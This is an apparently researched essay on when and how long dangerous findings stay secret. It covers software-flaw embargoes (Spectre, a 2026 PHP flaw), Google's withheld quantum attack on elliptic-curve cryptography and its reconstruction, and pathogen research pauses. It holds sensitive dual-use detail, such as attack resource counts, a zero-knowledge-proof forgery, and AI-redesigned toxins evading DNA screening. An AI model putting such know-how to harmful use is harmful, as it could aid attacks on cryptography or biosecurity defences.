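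Linux developers work in public, however, and outsiders noticed that they were hurriedly changing how the system protects its memory. In late December an engineer at the chip maker AMD explained in a public note why AMD's processors did not need the change, which strongly hinted at the flaw. The press reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned. The largest operating systems had fixes for Meltdown ready or nearly ready. Spectre was harder to fix, and later that month Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

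The fourth embargo concerned PHP, a programming language that more than 70 percent of websites use, by some estimates. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of two related flaws to 2024, when a developer noticed signs that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody found a way to exploit this, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The security team decided by consensus, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

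On 11 August 2026, Calif, a security firm that had begun auditing PHP twelve days earlier, reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The foundation made a fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

The secret held until 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release of the fix forward by a day. Hours before that release, Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, gave it to its customers, which meant attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's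 chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early distribution, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny.

At least one probable attacker seems to have known about the flaw before any of this. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement that one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attacks recorded an attempt to exploit PHP on 17 October. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the attempts it saw before the release would have worked on real systems.

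The PHP developers had a fix ready when the secret got out, but it was incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November they released patches for seven critical flaws, one of them left over from the October fix. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a fix, and the developers no longer update versions older than 8.2.

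Even so, the damage was smaller than many had feared. Researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had taken over 25 servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described no wave of attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. One explanation, which Tsai attributes to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that the attack must hit the same slot on a server repeatedly. This is easy on a test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests get in the way. If Bagley is right, this difficulty protected many unpatched sites after the secrecy ended.

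### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

An embargo can also fail without a leak, if someone else discovers the flaw. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often this happens.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 attack programs that an anonymous group of professionals had built between 2002 and 2016. Each exploited a *zero-day* flaw, meaning one with no public fix. Outsiders typically found and disclosed 0.87 percent of the flaws in the group's stockpile over 90 days, 5.76 percent over one year, and 40 percent over all 14 years.

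*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 records of mostly severe flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. A second party had also reported 12.7 percent of the flaws. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome (195 of 1,798) and 21.9 percent for Android (77 of 352), but only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were reported twice.

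People often quote a higher rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent a year. It comes from the version of the paper that Herr and colleagues published in July 2017, in which the rate reached 19.6 percent in 2016. They revised the paper that October after discovering that some of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports of a flaw by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system.

The two studies differ mainly because they observed different people looking for flaws. People who report flaws to Google often examine the same popular program with the same tools, so they frequently find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private attack developers look for different flaws and use different techniques, such as reading code by hand. Their study also counted a flaw as found by someone else only if it became public, so it missed any flaw that a spy agency also found and kept secret.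 Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that how often flaws become public is not quite the question that most worried critics. The 5.76 percent figure is probably too low as an estimate of how often an adversary finds the same flaw.

If others find a fraction *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The half-life, the time until others have found half of the original set, is therefore ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*) years.

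| Found by others each year | Source of the rate | Half-life | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 11.8 years | 1.4% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 5.1 years | 3.3% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, original (low) | 4.3 years | 3.9% |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, original (high) | 3.1 years | 5.4% |

The longest half-life in the table is hard to reconcile with Ablon and Bogart's other results. If others discovered a constant 5.7 percent of the remaining secret flaws each year, a flaw would stay secret for about 17 years on average, but Ablon and Bogart estimated 6.9 years. The 5.7 percent is a median of rates that varied widely, so periods with many discoveries barely affect it. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies a half-life of about 4.8 years, close to the figure from the revised paper by Herr and colleagues.

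Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery also makes embargoes look safer than they are. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At Android's rediscovery rate, a second party would report roughly one in eight severe flaws during that month, when the maintainers may have barely started on a fix.

### What AI has changed

These figures predate AI systems that can search large programs for flaws. The PHP case suggests that such systems make rediscovery faster, since two teams reported the same fault on the same day and a third, at the security company Wiz, reported another way to exploit it 13 days later. But Herr and colleagues mention a similar coincidence from 2014, when two teams, within days of each other, found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL that nobody had noticed for years. PHP was also getting unusual attention in August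 2026, because Calif was auditing it as part of an OpenAI programme. One such case isn't enough to estimate a new yearly rate.

There is better evidence that more people can now search for software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in the number of known flaws. He also reports that the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, to build a website that could copy files from Firefox visitors' computers. Attackers can therefore do some of this work even when AI companies give their strongest models only to selected users. Lambert still expects faster growth in attacks rather than a sudden jump, since finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

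The 2017 rates are best read as minimums for software that many people are searching with AI. If, for illustration, others now found flaws ten times as fast as in the revised study by Herr and colleagues, the half-life would fall from five years to six months, and the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo would rise from about 3 percent to 28 percent. Users may also have less time to install a fix once it is public. The developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. The WordPress flaw in 2026 took hours, though some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

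Shorter embargoes would reduce the risk of rediscovery, but they would give maintainers less time to get the fix right. The PHP developers had 71 days and still missed something. AI has also increased the number of reports they have to read. Between July and late October 2026, the team published 15 real flaws, but it also had to check over a hundred other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce. The developers could most easily have saved time before the embargo began, during the roughly two years when they knew something was wrong and, as far as anyone knows, nobody else did.

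## What happened when Google withheld a quantum attack in 2026?

Replacing a widely used form of cryptography takes years, far longer than fixing most software flaws, so anyone who finds a more efficient way to break it has to decide what to do with the method in the meantime. In March 2026, Google published the computing resources needed for such an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography but withheld the method. The attack would require a far larger quantum computer than any that exists. An outside researcher matched the attack about two months later.

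### What the attack would break

Elliptic-curve cryptography, a kind of public-key cryptography, protects web traffic, encrypted messages, software updates and electronic passports (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies also depend on it. They are unusually exposed, because a thief who forges a single signature can take the money and nobody can reverse the payment.

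The mathematics uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The starting point, G, is public. The owner of a secret number *k* adds *k* copies of G and publishes the result, P. This is quick even when *k* has nearly 80 digits, but no published method can recover *k* from P in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

A quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The computer adds *u* copies of G to *v* copies of P, for every *u* and *v* at once. Since P is *k* copies of G, the total is *u* + *kv* copies of G. If *k* is 3, then *u* = 5 and *v* = 0 give five copies, and so do *u* = 2 and *v* = 1. The total stays the same whenever *v* rises by one and *u* falls by *k*. Reading the memory at this point would show only one total, so the algorithm ends with a step that finds the spacing of the repeats, which gives *k*.

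Researchers measure how demanding such an attack is by counting the logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A *logical qubit* is a unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of physical qubits so that the machine can correct their errors. A *Toffoli gate* flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are slow and use a lot of the machine's resources, so their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

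Most of the work is adding points, and breaking a key on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use takes 28 additions. Google had two *circuits*, or sequences of gates, for a single addition. The one with fewer qubits needs up to 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Each addition also takes about 200,000 gates to look up a point in a table, so the whole attack needs about 81 million gates. Google gave the total as at most 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits. The attack needs few more qubits than a single addition because the computer can reuse nearly all of them from one addition to the next.

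The best earlier design with a practical number of gates needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits as Google's. Babbush and colleagues calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about 20 minutes. Half the work is the same for every key, so a computer that had done it in advance would need only about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes slightly longer than that on average to record a payment, so a thief could redirect a payment before it was recorded.

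### Publishing a proof without the method

Gidney, who designed the circuits at Google, found the improvement around the middle of 2025 and meant to publish it, as with earlier improvements, but this time the plan met resistance. Gidney estimated a chance of between 10 and 50 percent that a machine able to run the attack would exist within years. If it did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time.

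On 31 March 2026, Google published an estimate of the quantum computing resources the attack would need but withheld the circuits. Babbush and colleagues argued that the estimate should be public because people who think the attack is harder than it is may put off replacing vulnerable cryptography. They withheld the circuits because these could help an attacker and defenders could plan without them. Babbush and colleagues compared this approach to coordinated disclosure, in which people who find security flaws often delay publishing those that are hard to fix. Google had discussed its plans with the US government, and Babbush and Neven urged other teams to follow its example.

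An unsupported announcement that somebody could break a cryptocurrency might also do damage, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence. Google therefore supplied a zero-knowledge proof.

Such a proof can show that a program ran correctly on a secret input. If the program adds two secret numbers, for example, the proof can show that the answer was 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's program took a secret circuit as its input, counted the qubits and gates, and tested whether the circuit added points correctly. An ordinary computer could run these tests because Google had built the circuits from operations that such a computer can simulate for one input at a time. The proof showed that each circuit stayed within the stated limits on qubits and gates and gave the right answer on all 9,024 inputs tested.

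The circuit has too many possible inputs to test them all, but Shor's algorithm tolerates some errors. If a circuit is wrong for 1 percent of inputs, the attack fails at most 1 percent of the time. The probability that a circuit with more errors than that would pass 9,024 random tests is below 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10³⁹. Google could not pick easy tests because the program generated them from the circuit itself, and changing a single gate would have changed them all.

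Babbush and colleagues noted an irony. The proof itself relied on elliptic curves, so somebody with a large enough quantum computer could forge one.

### A forgery on an ordinary computer

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a zero-knowledge proof without a quantum computer. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented the forged proof, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's circuits on every measure. Google's original verification code accepted the proof.

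The forger, Keegan Ryan, had used two bugs in the program that tested the circuits. The program could run an operation that had an invalid code number without counting it as a Toffoli gate. It also allowed one qubit to be both the input and the output of an operation, which erased the qubit. A real quantum circuit can't do that because its gates must be reversible. Ryan's circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates and would not have worked on a quantum computer.

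Google fixed the bugs. Its scientific claim was unaffected, since the forgery gave no reason to think Google's own circuits were fake. But the forgery did show that readers had been relying on the quality of a computer program as well as on mathematics. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program with good instructions.

Trail of Bits also discussed what the hidden circuits probably had to do. The hardest part of adding two points is a division, and one common method needs about 512 extra qubits to stay reversible. A circuit using that method could not be as small as Google's without some way of avoiding those extra qubits.

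### The reconstruction

In early June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, published circuits of about the same size, with full details and code. The table uses the resource estimates in Schrottenloher (2026), *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, and the totals for the whole attack are calculated from the preprint's formula.

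| Circuit | Logical qubits for one addition | Toffoli gates for one addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits save qubits in the division. Circuits usually divide with a version of Euclid's method for finding a common factor, which shrinks two numbers by swapping, subtracting and halving them. A second pair of numbers changes alongside the first and builds up the answer, so the computer has to store both pairs at once. Schrottenloher's circuits shrink the first pair on its own and record only the choice made at each step, such as whether to swap. The first pair ends as 1 and 0, which frees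 its qubits, and the circuits then replay the recorded choices on the second pair.

Schrottenloher took this idea from a paper by Google's own researchers about a different quantum algorithm that also does a lot of multiplication. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, dates that paper to October 2025.

### Why it lasted two months

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and wrote that the Google team had not expected the method to stay secret through the year, because anyone who read its earlier papers could work it out. Quantum circuits share parts such as adders and multipliers, so a better multiplier improves many of them, and hiding one use of it requires hiding the others. Unlike McMillan and Abelson in 1940, Google's researchers knew what their earlier paper revealed, but they had already published it when they announced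 the attack.

Gidney also gave three reasons why this kind of disclosure would fail even without such a clue. First, announcing a solution but withholding it attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, people find a solution more easily once they know it exists. Third, criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the method. This would matter most if a machine able to use the method already existed.

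The dates fit the first two reasons. Nobody is known to have matched Google's circuits during the nine months or so when the company said nothing about them, even though the key technique was public for about five of those months. Schrottenloher matched them within two months of the announcement. But he already specialised in this problem and had recently co-written a paper on attacking elliptic curves with very few qubits, so he might have done it without the announcement.

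### Improvements with AI

On 30 May, days before Schrottenloher's preprint, a public contest called ECDSA.Fail opened, inviting people and AI agents to find smaller circuits for the same addition. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates, and the lowest score ranked first. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 people took part. By 26 July the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, for a score half that of Google's better circuit.

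The contest's task was a little easier than Google's, because one of the two points was an ordinary number that the computer did not have to hold in quantum memory. A version adapted for the full attack needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits. The teams count these resources differently, so the comparison is approximate.

Later entries went further, with one using fewer than a million gates and another only 813 qubits. A companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), describes a more cautious design with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates that made no detected errors on 100,000 new inputs. In October, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* examined an 893-qubit circuit that stayed within Google's published limit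 on gates.

AI agents helped with these improvements, but there is no sign that they ended the secrecy. Long and colleagues found no record of an agent applying Google's earlier technique to elliptic curves before Schrottenloher published. The contest had been running for only a few days by then, so this is weak evidence about whether agents could have done it.

### Should Google have published everything?

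Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly." That seems right for this attack, partly because the circuits are useless without an enormous quantum computer. As with bomb designs, an organisation that can build the hardware can probably also find someone as capable as Schrottenloher. Withholding the circuits would have protected people only from an attacker who had the computer but could not design the circuits. The circuits would also have had to stay secret until defenders had replaced their cryptography, and Google doesn't plan to finish replacing its own before 2029.

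However, Gidney's first two objections apply to announcing a result, so they would support saying nothing just as well as publishing everything. According to Babbush and colleagues, Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing researcher, has wavered between those two positions. Google makes a better argument against silence, which is that defenders need to know how few resources an attack now requires.

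Openness also helps future attackers. Within two months of Schrottenloher's preprint, contestants building on his method had halved the product of qubits and gates. For now, the information is more useful to defenders, because they have to plan already and nobody can run the attack yet. That could change if a large enough quantum computer were close to completion while much of the world still relied on elliptic curves.

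The two months measure how quickly a specialist can combine a published idea with the news that a solution exists. They are a poor estimate of how long a well-kept secret of this kind would last, because Google's team had already published the hardest part. Counted from Gidney's discovery, the finding stayed secret for about a year. Google's exact circuits were still unpublished in September 2026, but withholding them no longer protects anyone because better ones are freely available.

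In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also decided to withhold attacks on cryptography. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

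Like Google, the companies have told everyone that there is something to find. Their rivals may be able to find it with a sufficiently capable model instead of a specialist like Schrottenloher. The statement warns that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

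## What happened when biologists held back or paused dangerous pathogen work?

Some pathogen experiments are dangerous to carry out, unlike Google's quantum attack, because the altered microbe could escape from the laboratory. Withholding the paper doesn't prevent an escape, so biologists and governments have sometimes paused the experiments. They have also sometimes withheld results to keep them from people who might cause harm on purpose.

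### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The 1974 moratorium grew out of doubts about an experiment that Paul Berg was planning at Stanford in 1971. He intended to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made DNA much easier to splice. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

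Eleven scientists, including some who had invented the new methods, signed the resulting letter. They asked for a pause on experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments with DNA from animal viruses. They did not ask for a halt to putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but warned researchers not to do it lightly. They had no power to enforce these requests, but few laboratories could do the work yet, and the planned conference meant the pause would be short.

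About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without strict rules, and Joshua Lederberg feared that any guidelines would become law. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be sued if somebody fell ill. On the last morning the participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments would have to wait.

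The moratorium lasted seven months for most of the work. It was a much smaller sacrifice for researchers than the one Szilard had asked of Joliot in 1939, because nobody had to withhold a finished result. Every laboratory also stopped at once, so nobody expected to lose credit to a rival.

The rules that replaced the pause have lasted far longer. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared hazards failed to appear. The guidelines govern how researchers do experiments, not what they publish, and institutions must follow them to receive NIH funding. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them (*Request for Comment*, 2026). According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the current guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease.

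### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but people rarely caught it and hardly ever passed it on. Some virologists doubted that it could spread through the air between mammals. That year two NIH-funded teams showed that it could in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his team's result at a conference in Malta in September and sent a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method and sent a paper to *Nature*.

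The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In 2005 the board had approved publication of work on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, but this time it asked for details to be removed, which it had never done before. Its members feared that somebody could use the methods to start a pandemic, which nobody could undo. After Malta, anyone who followed the news knew that an airborne strain was possible, so the board could protect only the details.

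Fouchier thought that even this was unrealistic. Health officials needed the details to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and his team had listed well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts who ought to have them. In an interview that Bellovin quotes in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Fouchier predicted that once more than ten people had the information, it would "be on the street". He also argued that the work needed a specialist team and sophisticated facilities, and that terrorists had much easier options.

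The limit of ten people is too pessimistic as a general rule. IBM's designers kept their knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret for well over a decade, and the software makers who met about Dan Kaminsky's flaw kept it quiet for months. But those groups had a common employer or a fixed date for ending the secrecy. A thousand scientists and officials in dozens of countries would have had to keep the flu details secret indefinitely, so Fouchier was probably right about this case.

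Fouchier, who was defending his own paper, also said that no public health specialist he had spoken to opposed publication and that only biosecurity experts wanted to hold back. Critics of publication doubted that the details would help much, because many countries with H5N1 in their poultry sequenced few samples and shared the results months late. They also pointed out that a government or a well-equipped group might well have a specialist team.

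Other scientists worried more about lab accidents than about terrorists, and removing details from a paper would not prevent an accident. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause this kind of work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it.

In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, mostly of flu specialists. They concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them with parts removed, partly because nobody had a workable way to decide who should receive the missing details. Export controls and freedom of information law also made it hard for American officials to send those details to selected foreigners.

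The advisory board looked at revised versions of both papers at the end of March. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, which many people had not understood from earlier accounts. The board also heard new evidence that the details could help monitor wild viruses. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. In a letter that soon leaked, one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

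The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's request had therefore delayed the details by at most about four and a half months for Kawaoka's paper and six for Fouchier's. No full copy is known to have leaked in the meantime, and the secrecy ended because the board changed its mind.

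Other researchers might have ended the secrecy anyway by rediscovering the result, since two teams had already reached it separately within months of each other. Health agencies have since checked new bird flu samples for the changes the papers reported, and there is no public evidence that anybody has misused them. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that publication was safe, because such an attack would be rare even if the papers had helped make one possible.

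The researchers had planned to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In January 2013 they ended it for countries that had settled their rules for the work, and told colleagues with American funding to wait for new US guidelines, which came out the next month.

### A toxin that was less alarming than it looked

A second attempt at redacted publication succeeded in October 2013. Scientists at the California public health department had studied a baby with botulism and found what they took to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Standard antitoxins did not seem to work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to disclose the genetic sequence of such a discovery, but it published two reports and agreed that the sequence could be withheld until somebody had developed a treatment.

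The authors themselves had asked to withhold the sequence, after consulting government agencies, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had given way to a request. Hardly anyone needed the sequence for routine work. It would also have been hard to rediscover, because the laboratory withholding it had the only known sample of the strain. The reason for secrecy was easy to understand, since the poison had no antidote and publishing the sequence would mainly have helped people who wanted to use it to do harm.

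The sequence was withheld for about fourteen months, until scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration and their colleagues published the strain's genome in December 2014. By then other laboratories had samples, and their tests contradicted the original warning. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and an existing antitoxin neutralised it, as Maslanka and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2016.

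The Californians' caution probably helped a mistake to survive. Writing in *Risk Analysis* in 2018, Lewis and colleagues argued that withholding the toxin and its sequence had severely limited the number of groups that could work on countermeasures, and had also limited the number that could find out whether new ones were necessary. Walther Bothe's measurement of carbon went uncorrected in wartime Germany for a similar reason.

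Other biologists have kept results secret by not publishing them at all. In 2013 David Malakoff described two such cases in *Science*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Harold Garner's team thought of a way to mark laboratory strains so that investigators could trace them. They told some government agencies but did not publish, because the idea might also help somebody avoid being traced. In the 1990s, scientists at a US Army laboratory accidentally created a virus strain that resisted a potential treatment. They sterilised the whole experiment and wrote no paper. Both results seem to have stayed secret for about a decade or more, until the people involved mentioned them. Nobody knows how many similar cases there are, because outsiders learn of them only if the scientists choose to talk.

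### American funding pauses

In the summer of 2014, a series of safety lapses came to light at American government laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and disclosed that it had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. It asked researchers who already had such funding to pause voluntarily. People usually call such experiments *gain-of-function* research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

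The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the US Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for such proposals. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the department had approved new flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump replaced it with a broader executive order, which directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. The new policy was due in September 2025, but the White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts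 for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy in July 2026, ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A project that only "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes can still be funded if a new independent board finds that it falls outside the ban. Researchers who fail to report banned work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

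Researchers may find it hard to tell which side of this line their work falls on, because they have to predict whether an experiment carries a substantial risk or only a possible one, often before anyone has tried it. In a footnote, the government also tells them to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm, which is odd because the policy prohibits this research outright. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease.

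Huxiu reports that agencies had already suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This gives some support to Gronvall's worry. The American Society for Microbiology also objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

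NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had flagged would stay paused until it issued its own instructions, due around 17 November. Researchers were still waiting for them in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

The 2026 policy does much less about publication. It suggests that journal editors could give sensitive papers a stricter review, but doesn't require them to. A researcher's safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting a paper. The government is relying mainly on stopping the experiments, which avoids the problem the advisory board faced in 2011, when the results already existed and many flu researchers had heard about them.

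### What a pause in one country stops

The researchers' own pauses covered only scientists who agreed to them, however they were funded. The two recent American pauses also applied to scientists who disagreed, but only if they wanted American government money.

| Pause | Who had to stop | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Nobody was compelled, but researchers worldwide complied | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months |
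| Airborne H5N1 | The 39 flu researchers who signed | January 2012 to January 2013 | 1 year |
| US funding for some flu, SARS and MERS work | New US-funded projects | October 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years 2 months |
| US funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work | US-funded projects | Since May 2025 | 18 months by November 2026 |

Neither American pause covered privately funded research. In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with money from the American drug company Tonix and none from the American government. Tonix wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz argued that the benefits were doubtful and that the work had pioneered a technique that could help someone recreate smallpox.

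An American funding rule also cannot bind other governments. In May 2013, a few months after the researchers' pause ended, a team in Harbin, China, published work on hybrid H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals. In its 2026 policy, the US government encourages other countries to stop such research and acknowledges that stopping all of it even within the United States would take a new law. For now, universities that receive federal life science money have to report similar work they do with other funds.

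A funding pause still has some effect abroad, because the United States pays for a lot of the world's biology. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam depended on NIH for this work. But scientists with other funding can carry on, so the length of a pause in the table doesn't measure how long the world went without the research.

### Sharing details with a few people

The 2026 policy exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless countries or institutions of concern take part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor how AI is used in biology. One computational study has already led to a more elaborate version of the selective sharing that failed in 2012.

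Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a known toxin or pathogen. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins such as ricin on a computer. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all passed the checks, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the two researchers not to distribute their paper.

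The team treated the problem like a software flaw. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies and biosecurity groups to improve the screening software. The team published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches. The secret had lasted about two years, much longer than a typical software embargo. With the patches in place, an average of 3 percent of the potentially dangerous sequences got past four common screening tools, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

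The published paper omits the most sensitive data and code. To see them, a researcher has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, giving a name, an employer and a reason. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep it confidential. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

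The 2011 plan to share the flu details had no such organisation behind it. The Microsoft team also had an easier task, because the makers of screening software, who needed the details most urgently, had received them before publication. The scheme therefore has to serve only researchers who want to check or extend the work, and there are probably far fewer of them than Fouchier's thousand experts.

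It is too early to say whether the scheme works. Microsoft's account describes the rules but gives no figures for applications, refusals or leaks. Even if nothing leaks, outsiders may be able to produce similar data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

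Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict more than individual papers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access to the tools themselves, with tighter limits on the riskier ones. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the data used to train them. Developers would work with the most hazardous data inside a secure computing system, and reviewers would check what they took out. This could help with unreleased data, but not with data already on the internet.

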